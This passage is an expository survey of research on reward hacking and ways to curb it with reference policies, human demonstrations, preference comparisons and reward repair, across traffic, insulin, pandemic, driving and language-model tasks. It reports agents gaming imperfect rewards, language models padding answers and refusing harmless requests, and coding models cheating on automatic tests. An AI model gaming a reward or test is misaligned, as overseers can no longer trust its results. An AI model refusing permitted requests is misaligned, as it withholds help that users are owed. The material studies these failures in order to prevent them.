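Developers of language models already penalise departures from a reference policy, usually by measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's action probabilities and those of the reference policy in each state the model reaches. This penalty is easy to compute, but it can miss harm that builds up over many steps.

Suppose a machine starts in a good state and at each step may slip into a bad state, from which it never recovers. Under the reference policy, the chance of slipping is 1 per cent per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine spends about half its discounted time in each state. Under a policy that raises the chance to 2 per cent, it spends about two thirds of its discounted time in the bad state. Yet the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only about 0.004 in the good state and zero in the bad one.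 With rarer slips and a longer horizon, the difference in actions can be arbitrarily small while the difference in states remains. Laidlaw and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that almost any penalty based on actions alone fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

The same effect occurs in the insulin simulator. An agent optimizing for lower cost gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

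Pan and colleagues had already encountered a related problem when trying to detect reward hacking by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted one. A detector that averaged the differences over time ranked a hacking policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53 per cent of the time on the task with the blocked on-ramp and 45 per cent on the pandemic task. Guessing would score 50 per cent. A detector based on how much the differences varied over time scored 71 and 88 per cent on the same tasks.

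An occupancy penalty compares the states the policies reach as well as their actions. Nobody can calculate it exactly in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio ρ_π/ρ_ref for each step with a discriminator, as in Reward Gap Minimization. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this ratio from the task reward, trains the policy on the result, collects new trajectories and repeats. In the garden example, it would stop when the path and the flower bed had the same adjusted reward, about 1.4, and the route behind the shed had less.

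### Why chi-squared instead of KL

A designer could also apply the KL divergence to occupancy measures, but it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. If the reference policy crosses the flowers one time in twenty, an agent that always crosses has a KL divergence of 3.0, and the square root of its chi-squared divergence is 4.4. If the reference policy crosses one time in a thousand, the figures are 6.9 and 31.6. When the agent does something the reference policy almost never does, a large task reward is therefore much less likely to outweigh the chi-squared penalty than the KL penalty.

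### What the penalties achieved

The table gives the median true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues measured over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. "State" penalties compare only the states visited, while "state-action" penalties compare pairs of state and action. The last column covers a task in which a robot on a small grid must water tomatoes, but its task reward also counts every tomato as watered when the robot stands in a sprinkler.

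| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Task reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State penalty, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
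| State penalty, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action penalty, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty gave very poor results in every environment, even though the traffic, pandemic and insulin agents started as copies of the reference policy. The insulin results fit the theory best. Neither action penalty improved on the reference policy, while the state-action chi-squared penalty closed 86 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward.

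In traffic, the same penalty closed 84 per cent of the gap, but an ordinary penalty on actions closed at least 70 per cent, so comparing states mattered much less there. Training with the chi-squared penalty on states alone produced a policy hardly better than the reference policy. In the pandemic task, the best penalty closed only a fifth of the gap. The best policy there probably behaves unlike any strategy in the reference data, and if so, staying close to the reference policy rules it out.

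All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, which a designer could not have identified. At a quarter of its best strength, the state-action chi-squared penalty in traffic scored −54.35 instead of −1.15, almost as bad as no penalty. In the insulin task, three of the seven strengths tested beat the reference policy.

However, in the traffic, insulin and tomato tasks, the best strength tested for the state-action chi-squared penalty was a fifth of σ_task, which a designer can measure without the true reward. In the pandemic task, a fifth of σ_task gave −12.18, barely above the reference policy's −12.26. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but a fifth of σ_task seems a reasonable value to try first.

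### Where the reference policies came from

Laidlaw and colleagues obtained most of their reference policies by behaviour cloning, but little of the cloned behaviour came directly from people.

- **Traffic:** simulated drives by the Intelligent Driver Model.
- **Insulin:** doses from an automatic controller that the simulator's designers had tuned.
- **Pandemic:** a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments actually used.
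- **Language model:** example answers from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback.
- **Tomatoes:** a policy trained on the true reward, with 10 per cent random actions added.

Only the pandemic reference policy draws on recorded human decisions, and the penalties helped least in that task. The tomato reference policy already contains the information missing from the task reward, so its strong results are weak evidence that the method could work with human demonstrations. The reference policies in the other tasks come from sources that at least resemble what a designer might have available.

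### The language-model test

For the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues scored the quality of answers with two reward models, using one with 70 million parameters as the task reward and one with 8 billion as the true reward. They did not train a language model on the larger reward model for comparison, because enough optimisation could lead to hacking there too.

Action and occupancy penalties are equivalent in this setting because the agent gives one answer to each prompt, and its behaviour doesn't affect which prompts it sees. Even if each word counts as a separate action, the KL versions of the two penalties are equal, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. The equivalence no longer holds when a language model uses tools or has a longer conversation, since programs and other people then help determine what it sees next.

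The best scores with the KL and chi-squared penalties are close, at 16.81 and 16.94, but the chi-squared penalty was more reliable. It beat the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tested, whereas the KL penalty did so at two. Laidlaw and colleagues also used another language model to judge how often the trained model's answers beat the reference policy's. The five chi-squared runs won between 52 and 54 per cent of comparisons. The KL runs ranged from 12 to 54 per cent, because one of them hacked the reward. Even the successful runs therefore improved only slightly on the reference policy.

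### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues holds for every true reward with the given correlation, but it is looser than it needs to be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward in that set exactly. Their method, Max-Min, trains the agent to do as well as possible under it. If x is the policy's gain in task reward in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

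r x − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²)

again in standard deviations. For the garden policy that takes the path 91 per cent of the time, this formula guarantees a gain of 0.45, exactly the gain it achieves, where the earlier bound guaranteed 0.25. The match is exact only because the garden has three routes, which leaves very few true rewards consistent with the correlation.

Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the original occupancy penalty still visited some states that the reference policy never visited, because the discriminator had too little training to recognise them. They trained the discriminator for longer and repeated the earlier experiments. The table shows the true reward from these runs, with only the insulin figures in thousands.

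| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 |
| Original chi-squared penalty | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 |
| Same, with a better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | – |
| Max-Min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 |
| Max-Min with known features | −675 | −9.90 | – | – |

Max-Min did far better than the original penalty under the worst-case reward, as expected, since it optimises for that reward. On the true reward, it did better in the pandemic task, slightly better in the insulin task and worse in the other two. One advantage of Max-Min is that a designer can choose r by comparing worst-case scores, without knowing the true reward. In traffic, this procedure selected 0.3, which was one of only two values among the eight from 0.1 to 0.8 that beat the reference policy (the other was 0.4).

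In the pandemic simulator, the true and task rewards differ only in political cost, which the designer left out of the task reward. The difference between them therefore measures how much political cost each policy incurred. The reference policy incurred none, and neither did Max-Min, although political cost was not part of its training. The policy trained with the original penalty incurred about 2.2 points, enough to make it worse than the reference.

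The variant in the last row of the table assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designer can list. It incurred about 4 points of political cost but gained more than that on health and the economy, so it had the highest true reward. The designer can also read the worst-case weights to see which features the policy is most exposed to, though this is less useful when an important feature is missing from the list. When Liu and colleagues added political cost to the features in the worst-case test, this variant's score fell from 0.65 to −0.17.

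### Asking for comparisons instead

A designer with only a poor reference policy has little reason to stay close to it, but she can still use it as a point of comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this in Preference-Based Reward Repair, which learns a correction term g from judgements about pairs of trajectories. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the task reward plus the current correction.
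2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction again to all the answers so far.

The method assumes that people are more likely to prefer a trajectory the higher its return, with the odds growing exponentially in the difference. It chooses g to minimise

(error in predicting the answers) + λ₁ × (average g² on pairs the task reward ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (average g² on the better trajectory of pairs it ranks wrongly)

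where g² is the square of a trajectory's total correction. In the garden, the first policy crosses the flowers and the reference policy takes the path. A person prefers the path, although the model gives this answer a probability of only 12 per cent under the uncorrected returns of 7 and 5. The λ₂ term discourages changes to the path's reward, so the algorithm lowers the reward for crossing. A correction of −6 raises the probability to 98 per cent. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds, which lets later answers override the assumption that the task reward is mainly too generous.

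Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires noiseless answers that reflect how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour. The experiments used noisy answers based on total reward, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

In all four tasks (traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato, with three runs each), the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference policy. This policy's final performance matched or exceeded that of every alternative tested, including the best of the divergence penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues and methods that learn a whole reward from comparisons. After two rounds it was clearly ahead in every task except traffic, where it was level with one of the methods that learn a whole reward. It also matched or beat the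 alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, which is a poor policy to stay close to.

A program made all the comparisons by computing the true reward, because asking experts would have been too expensive. People would find these comparisons hard. Each insulin comparison would involve two 20-day glucose records, each with 5,760 five-minute steps. A person comparing two simulated epidemics might also overlook the political consequences of a lockdown, as the designer did when writing the reward.

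Unlike a penalty, the method produces a corrected reward that a designer can reuse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the corrected reward to train new policies from different random starting points. This worked reliably in the same simulators, but they did not test it in changed ones. Training for longer than during the correction gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated, so the corrected reward still contained errors that further optimisation could exploit.

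## Human driving data combined with a simple safety reward

Driving is one of the few tasks with large numbers of human demonstrations, because companies developing autonomous cars record large amounts of ordinary driving. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined over 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, with a task reward that covers only collisions and leaving the road. Most of the team worked at Waymo, a self-driving car company.

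### A reward for safety, recordings for the rest

The reward at each step is the sum of two terms:

- **Collision:** min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle.
- **Road:** −1 − e, limited to between −2 and 0, where e is how far the car is beyond the road edge in metres (negative while it is on the road).

Both terms are zero while the car keeps at least a metre clear. When it touches another vehicle or reaches the road edge, the corresponding term falls to −1. Nothing here gives the car a reason to keep to its lane, stop at a red light or even move, and a car parked in an empty street would earn the maximum. Those norms have to come from the recordings, which enter the training objective as an imitation term:

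maximise J_r(π) + λ × (average of log π(a | s) over the recorded steps)

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only to maximise the average log-probability it gives to the human driver's actions. Lu and colleagues added this objective, as an imitation term, to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both the imitation term and the safety reward guide the policy in situations like the recorded ones. In other situations, the imitation term has little influence, so the policy depends mainly on the reward.

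The imitation term is more lenient about new behaviour than the divergence penalty in the flower bed example, which became infinite if the agent did anything the reference policy never did. It penalises the agent for making the demonstrator's actions less likely. Suppose the demonstrator goes round the flowers in every recording, and the agent chooses once between going round and crossing. With λ = 1, the best policy still crosses half the time, and it stops crossing only when λ reaches 2.

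### Failure rates by difficulty

Lu and colleagues identified difficult segments with a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's own planners would have a collision or near miss there. All four agents in the table trained on the most difficult tenth of the data, which gave the best results overall. The table gives the percentage of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, and its last column gives the distance the car covered along the route as a percentage of the human driver's. MGAIL is an imitation method related to GAIL in which the agent practises in the simulator during training.

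| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Reward only (SAC) | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Reward and imitation | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The published reduction in failures of over 38 per cent is relative to MGAIL on the hardest 1 per cent of segments. On those segments, the combination failed 40 per cent less often than reward alone and 55 per cent less often than cloning. On the full test set, MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combination, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. The full set was sampled separately from the three difficulty sets, which may be why some agents did worse on it than on the hardest half. The reward therefore helps most in dangerous situations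 and may not help at all in ordinary ones.

The combined agent also drove a shorter distance than the imitators, and a slower car meets fewer hazards in ten seconds. Its lower speed probably isn't the main reason for its lower failure rate, though. The reward-only agent was even slower but failed more often than the combined agent, and adding a small reward for progress got the car considerably further without a major loss of safety.

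### What the reward-only agent did wrong

The agent trained without imitation swerved, accelerated abruptly and often chose the most extreme steering and acceleration available. It covered only 71 per cent of the distance that human drivers did. In one example it slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind. Its reward gave it no reason to keep up with traffic, although human drivers expect this of one another.

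Lu and colleagues say that the combination improves safety without compromising human-like behaviour, but their evidence that the behaviour stays human-like is limited. They compared the combined agent's overall distributions of steering and acceleration with those in the recordings, and the two looked similar. This comparison ignores timing, so a car that braked at green lights and accelerated at red ones could have the same distributions as a careful driver. They also did not have people rate the driving.

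A breakdown of 40 failures by each method gives some reason for doubt about the combined agent. Seven of its failures came from moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none of MGAIL's. Another 15 happened because the agent left the recorded driver's path and a replayed vehicle ran into it, compared with six for MGAIL. Replayed vehicles cannot react, so some of these collisions would not happen on a real road.

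### The reward also repairs the demonstrations

Competent drivers rarely come close to an accident, so recordings of their driving show little about how to avoid one at the last moment. Imitation training also does not specifically penalize a scrape more than any other small deviation. MGAIL clipped objects in 16 of its 40 failures, compared with eight for the combined agent. In one scenario, MGAIL hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined agent left enough room.

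The reward also made the agent depend less on the amount of data. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the most difficult 1 per cent of segments, cloning alone failed in 7.66 per cent of the hardest tests, up from 5.79 per cent, while the combination failed in 3.61 per cent.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives a similar example with two versions of one driving network that both start close to the road edge. The version trained by self-play, in which an agent practises among copies of itself, slows down and steers back to its lane, while the behaviour-cloned version drifts off the road. Self-play often puts the agent in positions this close to the edge, but they are rare in recordings of experts.

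### Choosing among human-like plans

Imitation learning can also generate candidate trajectories for reinforcement learning to choose between. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach at Nuro, another self-driving company. A network trained on human driving proposes several trajectories. One learned function estimates how much progress each will bring, and another estimates its risk. If any proposals fall below the risk limit, the agent chooses among them based on estimated progress. Otherwise, a recovery policy picks the least risky one.

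This keeps an explicit limit on risk, which Lu and colleagues' weighted sum lacks. But the agent can choose only manoeuvres that the generator proposes, so it may be unable to make an emergency swerve if the recordings contain none.

In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, the method collided in 16.8 per cent of scenarios, compared with 41.3 per cent for the imitation network alone. But it left the road more often, in 21.7 per cent of scenarios compared with 14.2 per cent. A SAC agent without the proposals had similar failure rates (18.0 per cent for collisions and 24.7 per cent for leaving the road) and stayed closer to the human driver's path, so the proposals did not make the driving more human-like by that measure. Booher and colleagues attribute the high failure rates to errors in the imitation network that build up as the car moves.

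The published figures for Nuro's own data appear to be scaled so that cloning is 100 on each measure. On that scale, the method cut collisions to 82 and the rate of getting stuck to 55. Adding plans from hand-written rules cut the rate of getting stuck to 17 but raised collisions to 88. Nuro has run policies trained this way on public roads, but the paper gives no results from those runs.

### Inferring a following distance from real drivers

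All these methods encode the norms of human driving in a neural network, where a designer cannot easily check them. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) tried to extract one of these norms as an explicit constraint. They used about 100 recordings from HighD, as the shared highway benchmark did, but learned from the recorded drivers instead of from trained agents.

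The known reward is for reaching the far end of the road without a collision, and the agent controls only its acceleration. The constraint can depend on the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle in front. The algorithm follows the usual loop of inverse constraint learning, and each adjustment to the constraint keeps the drivers' average cost at or below a threshold. Because the limit applies to the average, an occasional violation by a driver does not rule out the constraint, whereas it would in Scobee and Sastry's method.

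With no known rule to compare the result against, Gaurav and colleagues relied on indirect evidence:

- **Plausibility.** The required gap grew with speed. At 20 metres per second it was about 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the cars, and at 40 it was 125 to 150, or roughly 3 to 4 seconds in both cases. Many driving manuals advise two or three seconds, so this is cautious but believable.
- **Agreement with the drivers.** The constraint forbade fewer of the states that drivers had actually been in than the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method and a GAIL variant did. Those two also penalised very large gaps, which makes little sense as a safety rule.
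- **Accuracy where the rule is known.** On a simulated half-cheetah with a hidden wall, the mean squared error of the constraint was 0.05, compared with 0.35 for Anwar and colleagues' method.

None of these checks is decisive. A constraint that permits everything would agree perfectly with the drivers, as would one that forbids everything they did not do. The half-cheetah results also show that close imitation does not establish that a constraint is accurate, since the less accurate constraint produced behaviour closer to the demonstrator's on average. A stronger test would hold back some drivers' data and check whether the constraint permits their driving while forbidding the behaviour of an agent trained on the reward alone.

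Human habits can also make demonstrations suboptimal, in which case Gaurav and colleagues expect their method to find a different constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. A driver who hangs back because they are tired would then appear to be obeying a longer safe distance.

A second experiment used about 1,000 lane changes made with no other vehicles nearby, taken from ExiD, a similar set of recordings. The learned constraint discouraged sideways movement away from the target lane when the car was far from it, and allowed sideways movement in either direction when the car was close. Neither of the other methods found a sensible rule.

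### How far a simple reward goes without human data

More recent agents drive well on benchmarks without demonstrations, which raises the question of whether human data is needed. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) reward a car only for the share of its route it completes. Minor infractions such as speeding reduce the reward, and a collision ends the episode. They argue for this design partly because more detailed rewards create loopholes. One popular reward function rewarded the car at every step for standing still at a red light, and some agents learned to wait through the green light for the next red one.

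After 300 million training steps, Jaeger and colleagues' agent scored 64 on a difficult benchmark in CARLA, a driving simulator. That was 42 points more than the agent trained with the popular reward, though a rule-based planner with inside information about the scenarios scored 73. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from real recordings, their agent scored about 91 out of 100. They designed the reward so that the same driving would maximize both it and the CARLA score, so the CARLA result shows that the agent learned what the benchmark measures but is weaker evidence that people would find its driving normal.

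Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took self-play much further in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In their simulator, Gigaflow, agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of themselves. The resulting policy, trained without any human driving data, beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. In simulated traffic made up of copies of itself set to drive safely, it averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but they drive among other humans, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

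Gigaflow's reward is more detailed than the one Lu and colleagues used. It includes terms for staying centred in the lane and facing along it, and penalties for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and accelerating too hard. Its designers specified by hand much of the driving behaviour that Lu and colleagues' system learned from recordings of human drivers.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) had difficulty reproducing this approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. On one CARLA benchmark, their agents scored about 30, against 93 for Gigaflow. Some had learned to hack the traffic-light penalty, which applied when a car crossed a red stop line. The line covered only the incoming lane, so the cars drove around it through the oncoming lane.

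Sisask and colleagues also tested yielding in 63 scenarios where a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but the one with priority gave way 59 per cent of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scenario. The researchers had not penalised crossing these lines, because a driver should stop at them only when another car has priority, and they had found no general way to compute whether a car had yielded. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

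### Thirty minutes of human driving

Those 63 encounters were safe between copies of the same agent, but with a human on the main road they could end in a crash or a standoff. Many driving norms are conventions of this kind. Two cars meeting on an unmarked road are equally safe if both keep left or both keep right, so no safety reward can determine which side is correct.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data it takes to settle such questions. Their reward is 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They cloned a reference policy from a small sample of Waymo's recordings, then trained an agent by self-play for the equivalent of about 60 years, penalising divergence between its action probabilities and the reference policy's. Unlike Lu and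 colleagues' imitation term, this penalty applies in every state the agent visits, but it compares only actions, so it lacks the protection against gradual drift that occupancy penalties offer.

The table shows results on 10,000 new scenarios in which all other road users follow their recorded paths. SMART is a leading imitation method.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached goal without incident |
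|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with reference policy | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with reference policy | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with reference policy | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with reference policy | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

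Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car also left the road more than twice as often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The collisions became much less severe, with the share above 15 miles per hour at impact falling from 23 to 2 per cent. SMART's success rate is low mostly because it fails to reach the destination.

Cornelisse and colleagues also measured human-likeness with a standard score for how closely simulated driving matches recordings. The score rose from 0.680 with self-play alone to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data, and more data did not raise it further. The self-play agent rushed, finishing in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the agent with human data. SMART had the highest human-likeness score, 0.755, but had more collisions than the agents with a reference policy, so resembling human drivers did not guarantee safety.

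The thirty-minute figure somewhat understates the human contribution, because the starting positions and destinations in training also came from recorded drives. Even so, the result suggests that a little data can be enough to pick out one of several workable conventions. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses as its reference a large model of human driving, which takes far more data to train.

The value of self-play is less certain. *DriveZero* (2026) found that it had no consistent advantage over training one car among replayed and rule-based traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues found that agents trained directly against recorded traffic had even fewer at-fault collisions with it (0.2 to 0.3 per cent) than self-play agents, but did worse when they met copies of themselves. Recorded drivers cannot respond to the agent, so collision rates measured against them do not establish how it would fare among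 people who can. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios, the at-fault collision rate for the agents with human data rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

Some work still uses no human data. *SHRED* (2026), for example, trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together from computer-generated starting positions, with separate rewards for each type. Its designers therefore have to define acceptable behaviour for each one.

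## Language models: human-written answers and an exploitable reward model

A collision is easy to define, but nobody can write a formula for a good summary, so developers of language models often learn the task reward as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a network called the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

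The reward model learns to reward features that preferred answers usually have. If people preferred thorough answers, and thorough answers were longer, it may reward length itself. Rewarding length works fairly well for answers like the ones people compared. But training leads the language model to write answers longer than any that people compared, and the score keeps rising after the quality has stopped improving. Average speed fails as a reward in the same way in the traffic simulator.

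Even random errors in a reward model are a problem, because optimisation favours answers that the model overrates. Suppose a thousand possible answers are equally good and the model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average.

The usual protection is a KL penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour, but developers have to find the right strength by trial.

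### Aiming for the score of a human answer

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, change the target instead. For each training prompt x, their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration, takes a demonstration y_d, such as an answer a person wrote, and scores it with the reward model R. The language model's own answer y then earns

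−(R(x, y) − R(x, y_d))²

Suppose a person's summary of an article scores 4, and the model can write either a plain summary that scores 3.5 or a padded one that scores 7. Training on the raw score favours the padded summary by 3.5 points. Under the new objective, the plain summary earns −0.25 and the padded one −9. The highest reward is zero, for a score of 4, so training gives the model no incentive to exceed the person's score.

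The model generates its answer without access to the person's, so the best it can do is target the average score that demonstrations for such a prompt would get. It can reach that score with different wording.

### Wikipedia articles, film reviews and summaries

Rita and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They used another language model as a judge, asking it yes-or-no questions such as whether a person had written a text.

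In the first task, Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, continued Wikipedia articles. The reward was the average log-probability that an unmodified copy of the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in the continuation. Human text scores −1.95. A model trained to maximise the reward reached −0.19 by repeating the same few sentences, and the judge rated only 1 per cent of its texts as natural. The calibrated model scored −1.94, and the judge rated 33 per cent of its texts as natural, up from 20 per cent before training. However, slightly reducing the randomness with which the original model picks each token also raised the share of natural texts to 33 per cent, without any training.

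The second task was to continue positive film reviews from their first ten tokens. The reward came from a classifier that detects positive reviews.

| Training | Average score | Judged positive | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| None | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| Imitation | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Raw score, no penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Raw score, KL penalty of 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
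| Raw score, KL penalty of 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Calibration | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

Calibration prevented the collapse in naturalness and outperformed imitation on both judgements. The better of the two KL penalties did slightly better than calibration, but finding it took a search over many settings, whereas calibration has no penalty strength to tune.

The third task was to summarise Reddit posts. People chose each demonstration from a pair of generated summaries instead of writing it. In the last two rows of the table, the reward also includes a score for brevity.

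| Training | Average score | Length in tokens | Judged good | Judged verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 94% | 41% |
| Imitation | 0.03 | 44 | 76% | 74% |
| Raw score, no penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 99% | 84% |
| Raw score, tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 | 99% | 89% |
| Calibration | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 87% |
| Raw score and brevity, tuned weight | 4.68 | 50 | 99% | 44% |
| Calibration on both scores | 4.23 | 39 | 99% | 40% |

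When there are several scores, the method calibrates each one separately. It matched the demonstrations on both quality and length without searching for the right weighting between them.

The judge's ratings are weak evidence of quality. It rated 94 per cent of the original model's summaries as natural but only 80 per cent of the demonstrations. Rita and colleagues consider the judge useful mainly for spotting extreme failures. They say that calibration promotes more diverse language, but they report no direct measure of diversity. They measure how closely the spread of the model's scores matches that of the demonstrations. On film reviews, calibration and the stronger KL penalty matched the demonstrations' spread equally well.

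### What a matched score leaves out

The target limits the model to the demonstrator's score, even where a higher score would mean a better answer. The film reviews written with a KL penalty of 0.1 scored well above the human ones, yet the judge found them just as natural. Training on the raw score with no penalty made summaries wordier but did no other visible harm. Such a target is therefore most useful when the reward model is poor or the demonstrators are very good.

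A poor answer can also match the score of a good one. In the garden, the demonstrated path returns 5, so crossing the flower bed earns −(7 − 5)² = −4. But if another 5-step route went through a different flower bed, it would earn zero, the same as the path. This happened with the summaries, where calibration on quality alone matched the demonstrations' average score almost exactly but produced summaries more than three times as long. Adding the brevity score fixed this, but the researchers had to notice the problem first.

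The Wikipedia task shows the same weakness. One continuation from the calibrated model places Matthew Hopkins, an English witch-hunter who died in 1647, at the Salem witch trials of 1692. The log-probability of a text reflects how ordinary it sounds, so matching the human score does nothing to ensure the facts are right.

The method also needs a demonstration for every training prompt. Rita and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the demonstration's score instead, but they leave this to future work.

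### Separating the exploiting part of a reward

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) contrast a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning on a faulty reward to infer what objective it learned. Their method uses no human demonstrations.

For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the model before training, and train a new reward network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network learns to give high scores to answers that training made more likely. If training raised the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 1 per cent, its inferred reward is higher than that of an answer whose probability did not change by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. Under the method's assumptions, unlimited data would determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. This leaves much less ambiguity than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning,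 because the method uses behaviour from both before and after training.

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then splits the inferred reward into a sum of features that people can interpret. The developer supplies roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacked answers. The method flags any feature that raises the reward on these examples and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual. In a test on overlong answers, it flagged 22 features in four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

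Beigi and colleagues call the sum of the flagged features the hacking part of the reward and the rest the clean part. They tested four repairs:

- **Clean part only:** retrain the model on the clean part.
- **Subtraction:** retrain it on the clean part minus a multiple of the hacking part.
- **Constraint:** maximise the clean part while keeping the hacking part below a limit, with a Lagrange multiplier.
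- **Selection:** sample 16 answers per prompt, pick the one that scores best after subtraction, and imitate it.

The next table combines results from two tests. The first two columns of figures come from a test where the true reward is known, and the gap is the amount by which the task reward exceeds the true reward. The last column comes from a test of excessive caution and gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

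| Training | True reward | Gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Subtraction | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Constraint | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Selection | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

Even the simplest repair did much better than the KL penalty, though the published comparison covers only one penalty strength. After subtraction, the model also refused slightly more of the truly harmful requests (91.2 per cent, up from 89.8), so it had not simply become more compliant.

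Beigi and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with the five reward models used in training and found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. This shows that the method can recover the reward a model was trained on, including its flaws. The method relies on the labelled examples to separate out those flaws, so it is of limited use against a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents a method that infers an interpretable reward from expert demonstrations. The method trains a small discriminator to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers, using only a few features of each answer. It improved models both with and without earlier imitation training.

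### Cheating on tests in coding tasks

For coding tasks, developers often use automatic tests as the reward, but models can exploit these too. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every leading coding model it tested tried to hack the reward, even in an environment hardened against this.

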